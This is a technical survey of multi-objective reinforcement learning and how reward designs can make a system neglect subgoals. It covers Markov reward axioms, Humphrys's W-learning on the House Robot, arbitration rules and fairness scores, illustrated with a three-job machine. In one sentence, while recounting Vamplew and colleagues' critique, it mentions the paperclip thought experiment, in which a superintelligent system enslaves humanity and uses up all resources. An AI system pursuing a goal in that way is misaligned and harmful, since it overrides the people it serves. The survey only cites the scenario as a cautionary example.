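Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from a person's goals and ask what those goals must be like for a Markov reward to capture them. The hypothesis in their title is Sutton's view about maximising a single number. They represent goals as preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Their result rests on five axioms:

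- Completeness: the person prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when the person mixes each of them with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's preferences, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
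- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that can depend on the step.

The four axioms other than temporal γ-indifference come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theory. They guarantee that each history h has a utility u(h) such that the person prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The reward for step t after history h can then be the change in utility, u(h·t) − u(h), but this reward can depend on everything that has happened before.

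Temporal γ-indifference removes that dependence. Bowling and colleagues prove that the preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a Markov reward r with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t·h is the history h with step t put in front.

Preferring that every job gets done violates temporal γ-indifference on the three-job machine. A designer with this preference would rather do jobs 2 and 3 once each, in either order, than do one of them twice. If a single step on job 3 is at least as good as one on job 2, the axiom implies that "job 3, job 3" is at least as good as "job 3, job 2". If a step on job 2 is at least as good as one on job 3, the axiom implies that "job 2, job 2" is at least as good as "job 2, job 3". At least one of these cases must hold, and each contradicts the designer's preference. Bowling and colleagues trace Abel's two-state example to the same axiom and cite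 later work by Abel and others in which a richer state resolves it.

### Whether to give up an axiom

Problems with constraints can also violate independence and continuity. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between two actions, L and R, twice. It aims to maximise an expected base reward while keeping a second expected reward at or above zero. An even chance of RL or RR is better than LL because only the even chance meets the constraint. When each option is mixed equally with RR, both mixtures meet the constraint, and the one containing LL has the higher expected base reward. The preference therefore reverses, which violates independence.

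As printed, their example is flawed because the independence part works only if RR meets the constraint, while the continuity part works only if RR violates it. The three-job machine can show both independence and continuity failing with one set of numbers. Suppose the designer wants to maximize R₁ while keeping the expected value of R₃ at or above 0.1.

The designer's preferences violate independence. The designer prefers the 80/10/10 schedule to doing job 1 for ever, because the alternative earns nothing from job 3. A fair coin toss before the machine starts reverses this preference. On heads the machine follows the chosen policy, and on tails it does job 3 for ever. The expected value of R₃ becomes 0.55 with the schedule and 0.5 with the alternative, so both meet the minimum. The expected value of R₁ is 2 with the schedule and 2.5 with the alternative, so the designer now prefers the alternative.

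The designer's preferences violate continuity. A schedule with nine steps of job 1 and one of job 3 gives R₁ = 4.5 and R₃ = 0.1. The designer prefers it to the 80/10/10 schedule, and prefers the 80/10/10 schedule to doing job 1 for ever. Continuity requires some mixture of the nine-to-one schedule and doing job 1 for ever to be exactly as good as 80/10/10. But any chance of doing job 1 for ever, however small, brings the expected value of R₃ below 0.1 and makes the mixture worse than 80/10/10. Without that chance, the nine-to-one schedule is better than 80/10/10, so no mixture is exactly as good.

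The coin toss suggests that someone can insist on every subgoal without rejecting these axioms. The policy the designer now prefers does job 1 for ever on heads and job 3 for ever on tails. It meets the minimum for job 3 in expectation but neglects two jobs on every run, which a family with one robot has no reason to want. The family could instead judge each run separately, count it as good if the robot did each job at least once in every ten steps, and prefer the policy with the higher chance of a good run. Their preferences would then satisfy both independence and continuity. They would violate only temporal γ-indifference, and adding a record of waiting times to the state fixes that.

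A manufacturer with a whole fleet has a better reason to use an expected level. But it can still keep independence by treating the fleet as a single outcome and each coin toss as part of that outcome.

Giving up continuity means refusing even a tiny risk of neglect, whatever the gain elsewhere. Bowling and colleagues note that Melvin Hausner dropped the axiom in 1953 to obtain utilities with several dimensions. A real robot can always break down, so its designer would have to sacrifice every other goal to make the risk of neglect slightly smaller. Completeness may be easier to give up, as a householder may have no view on how many pieces of dirt are as bad as one fire. In that case, choosing a reward function means answering a question that the householder has left open.

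### Subgoals with different time horizons

The results on weighted sums assume one discount factor for all subgoals. Pitis asks what happens when they differ, as they might for a robot that serves two people, one more patient than the other. His example is an agent that either works or plays each day. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values:

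| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same calculation, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this is a general problem. He requires the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, Harsanyi's indifference condition and consistency over time, so that what the agent plans today for tomorrow matches what it will prefer tomorrow. He also requires that every objective count and that the method work for any set of objectives. No Markov aggregate meets all these conditions when discount factors can differ, because Harsanyi's theorem makes the aggregate a weighted sum with fixed weights, and consistency then requires it to have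 the same discount factor as every objective in it.

One solution is to let the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor, so after one day play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing once more and then working is now worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, while working from now on is worth 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. The agent only has to store one extra number per objective.

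This removes the inconsistency, but the agent still neglects play. The weight on play keeps shrinking relative to the weight on work, so the agent plays once and never again. Pitis's own objection is that the preferences of the first moment should not control the whole future, and he suggests letting the original weights gradually return. In his numerical example, the agent usually ends up playing every tenth day, but he also changes the objective so that it rewards play only after a stretch without it.

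### Rankings that other formalisms can express

Subramani, Williams and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying an objective. They asked which rankings of policies each one can express in every finite environment, considering policies that have no memory but can choose at random. No practical option was the most expressive. Long-run average rewards, linear temporal logic and reward machines (which give a reward function a finite memory) can each express rankings that the other two cannot.

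These differences correspond to different meanings of "attended to". Suppose the three-job machine does job 3 at each step with a small probability ε. For any ε above zero, it does job 3 infinitely often with probability 1, and for ε = 0 it never does. A temporal-logic formula can capture this jump, but a discounted return can't because it changes only slightly when the policy changes slightly. Subramani and colleagues show that this remains true with a reward machine. So with discounting and finite memory, no reward ranks policies purely by whether they do job 3 infinitely often, although the ten-step schedule shows that a reward can have a best policy that does job 3 infinitely often.

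Linear temporal logic has the opposite weakness. Each formula is either true or false of a run, so when nothing depends on chance, a formula cannot rank three fixed policies as good, better and best. It therefore cannot express that a step on job 1 earns more than a step on job 2, which earns more than a step on job 3. Long-run averages also leave out anything that happens only in an initial phase, including a job the system does once and never repeats.

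Some formalisms are more general, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive ones are impractical to optimise. For example, an arbitrary function of several expected returns can express a very wide range of rankings. The proof uses one reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which would mean about 13 trillion rewards for the House Robot.

### The dispute over scalar reward

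In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward, which they define as a single number, or scalar. They argue that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that a solution to the general problem will also solve special cases such as learning with several objectives. In one of their examples, an agent earns 1 point for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might have to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help and even build a company.

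Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted sums miss solutions in concave parts of the frontier and that no scalar can represent lexicographic preferences. They also reverse the argument about generality, arguing that methods for several rewards cover the scalar case, which is just a list with one reward, but not the other way round. They compare the pebble example to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent system told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources.

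The objection about dents is correct for weighted sums, but Silver and colleagues are not limited to weighted sums of predefined rewards. Vamplew and colleagues' biological evidence is also weaker than it looks. They conclude that no fixed exchange rate between drives exists because the brain values food more when an animal is hungry. But a single Markov reward can also give food a higher value during hunger if hunger is part of the state.

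A scalar reward can also make an agent attend to many things if earning the reward requires all of them. A squirrel that maximises its survival time has to find food and watch for predators, since neglecting either would kill it. A subgoal has this protection only if neglecting it eventually reduces the reward. Humphrys's early points system gave dirt no such protection.

Vamplew and colleagues accept that something similar happened in nature, where selection for reproduction alone produced animals with many separate drives. Their stronger point is that even if a suitable scalar reward exists, a designer may be unable to construct it, and they think specifying several rewards directly is usually easier. Silver and colleagues' hypothesis offers little help with constructing such a reward, and lecture slides from McGill University describe their paper as a thought experiment about whether the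 pursuit of reward could serve as a single formulation of the problem.

Separate rewards also make it easier to change priorities. Suppose the designer of the three-job machine decides on shares of 60, 20 and 20 per cent instead. A machine trained only on the ten-step schedule has learned nothing about what each job earns, so the designer has to write a new reward and retrain it. A system that has learned the three returns separately can use those returns to work out a new division of its time.

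## Letting subgoals compete for control

One way to keep the subgoals' rewards separate is to give each subgoal its own learning program. Each learner works out which action would be best for its own subgoal alone. At each step, an arbitration rule chooses which learner's action the system carries out. Humphrys expected this design to protect minor subgoals, because a learner that rarely matters could still take control when it does matter.

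His learners use Q-learning, a standard method for estimating action values. The action value Qᵢ(x, a) is the expected discounted reward for learner i if the system takes action a in state x and then always does what is best for subgoal i. When the system moves from state x to state y and learner i receives the reward rᵢ, the learner shifts its estimate towards rᵢ + γ maxᵦ Qᵢ(y, b), where γ is the discount factor and b ranges over the actions available in y. These values are too optimistic when learners share a system, because another learner may take control at the next step.

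### Four rules for choosing an action

Let aᵢ be the best action for learner i in the current state x. If the system takes action a instead, learner i loses Qᵢ(x, aᵢ) − Qᵢ(x, a), where Qᵢ is the learner's action value. Humphrys calls the action value the learner's happiness and the loss its unhappiness, and he compares four rules for choosing the system's action.

| Rule | The system takes the action a with |
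|---|---|
| Maximise the best happiness | the highest maxᵢ Qᵢ(x, a) |
| Minimise the worst unhappiness | the lowest maxᵢ [Qᵢ(x, aᵢ) − Qᵢ(x, a)] |
| Maximise collective happiness | the highest Σᵢ Qᵢ(x, a) |
| Minimise collective unhappiness | the lowest Σᵢ [Qᵢ(x, aᵢ) − Qᵢ(x, a)] |

The two collective rules always choose the same action, because the sum of the learners' best values is the same whichever action the system takes. They differ only in the information the learners need. A learner can find its losses by trial even if it has no values for the other learners' actions.

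The best-happiness rule ignores every learner except the one with the highest value. Suppose learner 1 values two actions at 1.1 and 1, and learner 2 values them at 0 and 0.9. The rule picks the first action, so learner 2 loses 0.9, although learner 1 would have lost only 0.1 with the second. Larger rewards for learner 2 would fix the choice in this state, but they would worsen the problem in a state where the learners' positions are reversed.

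Humphrys's main argument against the collective rules uses seven learners and two actions.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to learner 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Value to each of the other six | 3 | 5 |
| Sum of values | 28 | 30 |
| Largest loss | 2 | 10 |

The sum favours action 2, and the worst-unhappiness rule favours action 1. Humphrys points out that learner 1 must have an opportunity that won't soon return. If the system could take action 2 and come straight back, learner 1's value for action 2 would be 10γ², which is 3.6 with his discount factor of 0.6. If the system follows the majority, it may permanently lose the chance to achieve learner 1's subgoal.

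He also gives a case that favours the collective rules.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to learner 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Value to learner 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Value to learner 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to learner 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of values | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.98 |
| Largest loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Action 4 is nearly perfect for three learners out of four, and the sum is highest for it. The worst-unhappiness rule scores all four actions equally, so it might choose action 3 and leave three learners with nothing. Humphrys thinks such states are rare, because a state that is critical for one subgoal will usually be routine for the rest. How rare they are depends on the environment, and he did not test this claim.

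### How W-learning works

To apply the worst-unhappiness rule directly, every learner needs a value for every action. W-learning, the algorithm that Humphrys invented, does without this. Each learner keeps a number Wᵢ(x) for each state x, and the learner with the highest number controls the system in that state. After each step, every other learner shifts its W-value towards

Qᵢ(x, aᵢ) − [rᵢ + γ maxᵦ Qᵢ(y, b)],

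which is what it expected from its own best action minus what it got from the action the system took. If a learner's losses push its W-value above the leader's, it takes over.

The leader's W-value stays fixed while it leads. The leader's average loss is zero, so updates would lower its W-value until another learner took over, and control would keep switching between learners.

Humphrys shows that if each learner has exact values for its losses, a contest among n learners lasts at most n + 1 rounds. Each new leader has a higher W-value than the one before. A learner can lose the lead and regain it, but it then wins the contest, because its W-value is higher than any loss it causes the others.

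The result may still depend on which learner starts in control. In one of his examples, learner 1 loses 3 when learner 2 is in control, learner 2 loses 9 when learner 3 is in control, and all other losses are zero. If learner 2 starts in control, learner 1 replaces it and no learner loses anything. If learner 3 starts in control, learner 2 replaces it with a W-value of 9. Learner 1's loss of 3 is then too small to win control, even though no learner would lose anything if learner 1 were in control. W-learning therefore only approximates the worst-unhappiness rule.

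When the learners have values for one another's actions, they can calculate their losses and run the whole contest again at every step. Humphrys calls this Negotiated W-learning. With eight learners in the House Robot, the contest took an average of 2.3 rounds to find a winner.

Later researchers rebuilt the design with deep neural networks. *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values* (2017) trains one network per objective to learn both action values and an extra output called the decision value. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation in Autonomous Systems* (2024) uses Deep W-Networks to configure a system, balancing average response time against configuration cost. Each objective has one network for its action values and another for its W-values, and the objective with the highest W-value determines the configuration. The W-networks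 start training after the action-value networks to keep learning stable.

### The House Robot scores

Humphrys compared these methods on the House Robot, using the repaired points system. The competing methods had eight learners: one each for dirt, the base, strangers, family members and fire, and three more for unidentified people, walls and the middle of open spaces. Each learner observed only the part of the state that mattered to its own reward. Together they needed 1,440 action values, compared with 10.8 million for a single learner that observed everything.

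| Method | How it chooses | Reward sizes tuned by genetic search | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | one learner trained on the points | no | 6.285 |
| Hand-coded program | strict priorities | no | 8.612 |
| W-learning, partial view | W-values based on each learner's part of the state | yes | 13.446 |
| Hierarchical Q-learning | a switch, trained on the points, picks one of five learners | no | 13.641 |
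| W-learning, full view | W-values based on the whole state | yes | 14.871 |
| Best happiness | highest action value | yes | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | losses calculated afresh at each step | yes | 18.212 |

The top score was almost three times that of the single learner. Humphrys did not test the collective rules or the exact worst-unhappiness rule. The results give mixed support to minimising the worst loss, since two of the three versions of W-learning scored below the best-happiness rule. Humphrys attributes this to the environment, in which one learner could seldom gain much from a small concession by another.

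The single learner's low score also needs careful interpretation. In principle, no method can beat Q-learning trained directly on the points if the state contains everything relevant and the program has unlimited time and a separate entry for each combination of state and action. Humphrys's program had none of these advantages. It used nine small neural networks, one per action, each with ten hidden units, which he chose because that size performed best. He suggests that frequent or large rewards drowned out rare or small ones as the networks generalised from one state to another.

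The genetic search also helped the competing methods. For each method, it bred 60 sets of reward sizes over 30 generations and scored each set on the points system for 20,000 steps. The table reports the best score from each search, so part of each score may be luck. Humphrys defends the search as the only way to put all the methods on one scale, because the competing learners never receive the points. But the search used the points to choose reward sizes, so the weighted sum still shaped the behaviour of methods that were meant to do without one.

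He concedes that he did not measure how often the robot served each subgoal, which is the most serious gap for the question of neglect. The points do rule out some kinds of neglect. A large fire that keeps burning loses the robot 60 points per 100 steps, while all the dirt that people drop is worth about 33, so a robot with a positive score almost certainly put out fires. However, a robot that ignored strangers would lose at most 10 points per 100 steps, so a total of 18.212 does not show that his robot followed them.

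A system can serve a subgoal whose learner never wins control, so a check for neglect has to use the rewards rather than a count of how often each learner takes control. In the best solution that Humphrys analyses in *W-learning with subspaces (test in House Robot)*, the learner for the base has too small a reward to have any influence. The robot still visits the base often, because the learner for open spaces keeps bringing it towards the middle of the house. Similarly, the learner for unidentified people mostly drops out of the contest because the learner for strangers already takes the robot to them.

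His remedy for a neglected subgoal also relies on someone watching the robot. The designer slowly raises the reward of that subgoal's learner until it starts to win "the one or two absolutely crucial states that it needs". This works more gradually than raising a weight on the three-job machine, because the stakes in the House Robot vary from state to state, so a learner with a larger reward can gain a few states at a time.

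### Competition on the three-job machine

The three-job machine has no such variety. Suppose it has three learners, one per job. Learner 1's loss is calculated as if the machine will do job 1 from the next step onwards, so if the machine does another job now, the loss is only the 5 points missed at this step. The corresponding losses for the other two learners are 3 and 1. These losses don't depend on the discount factor, and they never change.

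| The machine does | Loss to learner 1 | Loss to learner 2 | Loss to learner 3 | Largest loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Job 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Job 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Doing job 1 minimizes both the largest loss to any one learner and the total loss. Job 1 also has the highest single action value, 5/(1 − γ). Under all four rules, the system therefore does job 1 for ever, just as it does under the plain sum. W-learning gives the same result. If learner 3 leads first, learner 1 takes over with a W-value of 5, which the other two learners' W-values can never exceed.

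So a system that minimises the worst unhappiness can still drop a subgoal, because the rule compares what each learner would lose at the current choice and doesn't count what it has already lost. After a million steps without job 3, learner 3's loss is still 1. Humphrys intended this. He says he is "unconcerned about agents being frustrated for long stretches of time" and wants control to change only for a reason in the current state. He assumes that after the system has attended to a subgoal for a while, that subgoal usually becomes less urgent or the others become more urgent, but neither happens on this machine.

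Rescaling the rewards doesn't help. If the designer multiplies them by c₁, c₂ and c₃, the losses become 5c₁, 3c₂ and c₃, and the job with the largest product wins every step. A weighted sum gives the same products and thresholds.

Varying stakes would get job 3 chosen again, but in this example the plain sum would choose it too. If job 3 gave a reward of 6 on every tenth step, both the worst-unhappiness rule and a machine that maximised the total would choose it on those steps. The rule improves on the sum only in cases like the seven-learner table, where many small stakes add up to more than a single large one.

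Randomness can also bring job 3 back. Humphrys suggests drawing the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(Wᵢ/T), where T is called the temperature. A high temperature makes the chances nearly equal, and a low one almost always picks the highest W-value. He lowers the temperature during training but prefers to leave a little randomness in the finished system. With W-values of 5, 3 and 1 and a temperature of 1, the machine would spend about 87 per cent of its steps on job 1, 12 per cent on job 2 and 1.6 per cent on job 3. At a temperature of 0.5, it would do job 3 about once in 3,000 steps. At either temperature, the machine does every job infinitely often with probability 1, but there is no limit on how long a job can wait between turns. Job 3's protection comes from the random draw, which a designer could also add to a system that maximised a weighted sum.

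### Why adding action values can cause dithering

A system dithers when it keeps changing direction, or fails to choose one, and so completes nothing. Humphrys argues that adding up action values encourages dithering. Each learner estimates its values as if the system will follow that learner's plan from the next step on, so the sum combines the values of several futures when only one can happen.

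Suppose a robot is at a junction of three corridors, each two steps long and ending in a job that pays 1 point, once. The robot can step into a corridor or stand still, and the discount factor is 0.6. The learner for each job assigns a value of 0.6 to stepping towards that job, because the robot can then arrive on its second step. It assigns 0.36 to standing still, which delays the earliest arrival to the third step, and 0.216 to stepping into a different corridor, which delays it to the fourth because the robot must come back.

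| Action at the junction | Values to the three learners | Sum of values | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step into one corridor | 0.6, 0.216, 0.216 | 1.032 | 0.384 |
| Stand still | 0.36, 0.36, 0.36 | 1.08 | 0.24 |

The collective rules make the robot stand still. It faces the same choice at the next step, so it stands there forever and earns nothing, although every learner's values predict a reward soon. The same happens with any discount factor between 0.5 and 1.

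The exact worst-unhappiness rule also fails in this example, because standing still minimizes the largest loss to any learner. Humphrys expected that rule to do even better in the House Robot than Negotiated W-learning, partly because it can pick a compromise that is no learner's first choice. He also warned that a system that always compromised would never finish anything, as happens to the robot at the junction.

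W-learning avoids the problem because it chooses only among the learners' best actions, and standing still is not one of them. Whichever learner wins, the robot takes one step into its corridor. That learner would now lose 0.64 if the robot turned back, while the other two would each lose only about 0.23 if it continued. The robot therefore continues and collects the reward.

Humphrys gives a more general reason why a system using W-learning tends to finish one task before switching to another. With a discount factor of 0.6, a learner loses 0.4 from a one-step delay if a reward of 1 is immediately available, but only 0.24 if the reward is one step further away. W-values therefore rise as a reward gets closer. He applies this to Marvin Minsky's example of a hungry and thirsty animal with food to the north and water to the south. If the animal always acts on its stronger need, it walks north,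 eats a little, becomes more thirsty than hungry and sets off south before it has eaten enough. With W-learning, the nearby food keeps the feeding learner in control for longer.

Changing how the learners estimate values can also make the sum reliable. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) have each learner send its values for all the actions to an arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest sum. They replace Q-learning with Sarsa, a method that updates each value using the action the system actually takes next. The values then describe a future in which all the learners share control. At the junction, a policy of standing still for ever would be worth 0 to every learner, so it would no longer appear to be worth 1.08. They show that the whole system then reaches an optimal policy, whereas separate Q-learning leads to worse behaviour.

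The optimum here is the highest total reward, so correcting the dithering means maximizing the plain sum again, which drops jobs 2 and 3 on the three-job machine.

### Comparing values between learners

Apart from the random draw, every rule so far counts a point of reward equally for every learner. Humphrys accepts this because the designer uses the size of the rewards to make one learner stronger than another. He rejects putting all the learners on a common scale, for example by dividing each W-value by the spread of that learner's action values, because that would fix their relative strengths and take away the designer's control over them.

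His approach is less suitable when different people write the learners. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) tested this on a simulated rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. One learner earned 1 point for food and lost 0.1 on every other step. The other lost 1 point for meeting the wolf and earned 0.1 on every other step. With these rewards, adding up the learners' Sarsa values worked well. When they multiplied the wolf learner's rewards by ten, as if someone else had written it, the rabbit's score settled at a clearly lower level.

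Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argued that no arbitration rule can be ideal. Simpkins and Isbell set out the five conditions in that argument:

- Universality: the rule works for any set of learners.
- Unanimity: if every learner ranks one action highest, the system takes it.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: whether the rule favours A or B does not depend on whether C is available.
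- Scale invariance: multiplying one learner's values by a constant does not change the choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no single learner always gets its way.

With three or more actions, no rule meets all five conditions. This result is a version of the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, with learners as the voters and actions as the candidates.

Adding up values violates scale invariance, as the rabbit shows. The worst-unhappiness rule violates both scale invariance and independence. Suppose learner 1 values actions A and B at 3 and 0, and learner 2 values them at 0 and 4. The largest loss is 4 under A and 3 under B, so the rule picks B. If action C is added, worth 6 to learner 1 and −2 to learner 2, the largest losses become 4 under A, 6 under B and 6 under C. The rule then switches to A, although neither learner's values for A or B have changed.

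Arrow's theorem has only limited bearing on neglect, because none of its five conditions requires the system to serve every subgoal. Non-dictatorship comes closest, but it forbids only a rule that always follows the same voter, whatever the others want. On the three-job machine, learner 1 wins every step because of the particular rewards, and another learner would win if the rewards were different. A rule can therefore satisfy non-dictatorship and still leave two jobs permanently undone.

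Simpkins and Isbell's solution is to give up non-dictatorship. Their method, Arbi-Q, trains another learner, the arbitrator, to pick which learner controls the system in each state. The arbitrator has its own reward and doesn't use the learners' action values, so their scales don't matter. In the rabbit experiment, Arbi-Q scored about as well as adding up comparable values, and multiplying the wolf learner's rewards by ten didn't hurt its performance. The design resembles the switch in Humphrys's test of Hierarchical Q-learning.

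Someone still has to write the arbitrator's reward, which is a single number. Simpkins and Isbell gave the rabbit 1 point for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. A rabbit that always avoided the wolf and never ate would still earn half the maximum.

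## Scores that depend on the worst-served subgoal

The competing learners dropped job 3 because they compared only what each would lose at the current step, regardless of how long job 3 had waited. A designer can instead calculate each subgoal's return separately, then combine the returns with a formula that penalises a low return on any subgoal. The formula must be nonlinear, because a linear one is just a weighted sum. Skalse and Abate proved that, outside special cases, no Markov reward ranks policies in the same order as such a formula. Optimising these formulas therefore requires specialised algorithms or a larger state.

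### What each score chooses

The simplest of these scores is the lowest return, min(R₁, R₂, R₃), and maximising it is called the maximin rule. For the three-job machine, the minimum is highest when the returns are equal, because moving time from a better-served job to the worst-served one raises the minimum. Setting 5p₁ = 3p₂ = p₃ gives shares of 3/23, 5/23 and 15/23 and a return of 15/23, about 0.65, for each job. Job 3 gets almost two thirds of the time because it yields the least reward per unit of time. A policy that drops a subgoal scores 0, so it never maximises the minimum if some other policy gives every subgoal a positive return.

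The designer can choose the balance by dividing each return by a target before taking the minimum. The score min(R₁/4, R₂/0.3, R₃/0.1) is highest only when the shares are 80, 10 and 10 per cent, and no weighted sum can make the machine keep to that split. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) note in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a weighted minimum of this kind can recover the whole frontier of a convex set of returns.

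Nash welfare, which comes from John Nash's work on bargaining, is the geometric mean (R₁R₂R₃)^(1/3). Maximising it is the same as maximising the product, or the sum of the logarithms. For the machine, the product is 15p₁p₂p₃, which is highest when the jobs get equal shares, giving returns of 5/3, 1 and 1/3. Dropping any job makes the product 0. The units of the rewards don't affect which policy is best, because multiplying job 3's reward by ten multiplies every policy's product by ten. If the score were the minimum return, the same change would cut job 3's share from 65 to 16 per cent.

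The generalised Gini score was, according to *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), originally a measure of income inequality. It sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight:

w₁R₍₁₎ + w₂R₍₂₎ + w₃R₍₃₎, with w₁ > w₂ > w₃ > 0,

where R₍₁₎ is the lowest return and R₍₃₎ the highest. The weights follow the ranking, so a subgoal's weight rises when it becomes the worst served.

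Maximizing this score can leave a subgoal with no reward. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, equal returns on all three jobs score 0.652. Returns of 1.875 on jobs 1 and 2 and nothing on job 3 score 0.3 × 1.875 + 0.1 × 1.875 = 0.75, the highest score the machine can reach. The score rises whenever reward moves one for one from a better-served subgoal to a worse-served one without reversing their order, but this machine must give up 5 points on job 1 or 3 on job 2 for each extra point on job 3.

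Equal returns score highest on this machine only if the lowest return has a weight above 15/23 and the highest return has a weight below 3/23. Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are enough. In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) made each weight half the one before. With three subgoals, that gives weights of about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, and the machine would drop job 3.

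A soft minimum adds up f(R₁), f(R₂) and f(R₃), where f rises more slowly as the return R grows. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) propose several soft minimums in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*. One uses f(R) = 1 − e^(−R). Another, which they call SFELLA, uses ln(1 + R) for positive returns and 1 − e^(−R) for zero or negative returns.

The exponential version gives job 3 a fifth of the time when applied to the machine's average returns, but the logarithmic version gives it none. Both results depend on the units. If every reward were halved, the exponential version would also give job 3 no time. If the logarithmic version used totals over ten steps instead of averages, job 3 would get 28 per cent of the time.

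One threshold rule instead counts how many subgoals reach a stated level. The machine can reach levels c₁, c₂ and c₃ together only if c₁/5 + c₂/3 + c₃ is at most 1, so it can reach 0.5 on all three jobs but not 1 on all three. If the stated level is 1, the machine gets the highest count by satisfying jobs 1 and 2, and it gets no credit for partial effort on job 3.

Thresholded lexicographic order is a lexicographic order that ignores any part of a subgoal's return above the level set for that subgoal. Suppose the machine must bring job 3 up to 0.1, then job 2 up to 0.3, and then do as much of job 1 as possible. The result is the 80/10/10 split. If job 2 instead comes last, after a job 1 with no limit, the machine drops job 2.

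| Score | Shares of jobs 1, 2 and 3 (%) | Returns | Total | Can it prefer dropping a subgoal that it could serve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 13, 22, 65 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 1.96 | no |
| Nash welfare | 33, 33, 33 | 1.67, 1.00, 0.33 | 3.00 | no |
| Gini, weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 37.5, 62.5, 0 | 1.88, 1.88, 0 | 3.75 | yes |
| Soft minimum, exponential | 36, 43, 20 | 1.81, 1.30, 0.20 | 3.32 | yes, if rewards are small |
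| Soft minimum, logarithmic | 57, 43, 0 | 2.83, 1.30, 0 | 4.13 | yes |
| Priorities with levels | 80, 10, 10 | 4.00, 0.30, 0.10 | 4.40 | yes, if it has no level or a low priority |

### Scoring steps, runs or expected returns

These scores work only on each subgoal's total or average reward over many steps. At any single step, the machine gets no reward for two of its subgoals, so the minimum and the product of that step's rewards are both 0. Adding up these single-step scores would give every policy the same total of 0.

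The order of scoring and averaging also matters when outcomes depend on chance. A designer can score the expected returns, or score each run and take the expected score. Suppose the machine picks one of three jobs before it starts, with probabilities 3/23, 5/23 and 15/23, and does only that job forever. The minimum of its expected returns is 15/23, the highest possible, but the minimum on each run is 0 because the other two jobs are never done.

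*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a less extreme example, in which the score is the logarithm of the product of two returns. With numbers similar to the paper's, one option earns 9 for the first subgoal and 1 for the second, another earns 1 and 9, and a third earns 4 and 4.

| Choice | Product of the expected returns | Product on each run |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin between (9, 1) and (1, 9) | 5 × 5 = 25 | 9 |
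| Always (4, 4) | 16 | 16 |

Scoring the expected returns favours the coin toss, while scoring each run and averaging the scores favours (4, 4). For concave scores, such as the minimum, Nash welfare and the Gini score, the expected score is never higher than the score of the expected returns.

Kim and colleagues then trained both kinds of policy on a simulated taxi with two groups of passengers and tested each over 100 episodes. The policy trained on the score of each episode consistently served both groups within an episode. The policy trained on the score of expected returns served only one group per episode, but varied which one, so service was balanced only across episodes. A family's only household robot therefore needs to be trained on the score of each episode.

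When each run is scored separately, a system generally has to remember what it has already earned to choose its best next action. Suppose the score is the product of the totals for two subgoals, and the system earns 1 point for each at its first step. It can then add (8, 0), (3, 3) or (0, 8). The middle option is best, with a product of 4 × 4 = 16. If the first step had earned 2 and 0 instead, the last option would be best, with 2 × 8 = 16 compared with 5 × 3 = 15 for the middle one. This change in the best action can occur even if the state is otherwise the same.

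Skalse and Abate say that the maximin rule may need a policy that changes with the rewards it has received so far. This is true when the rule scores each run. Siddique and colleagues prove that when the rule scores expected returns, a memoryless policy is enough if it can choose at random. For example, the machine can draw its job at each step with probabilities 3/23, 5/23 and 15/23. With probability 1, its long-run averages in a run are then equal.

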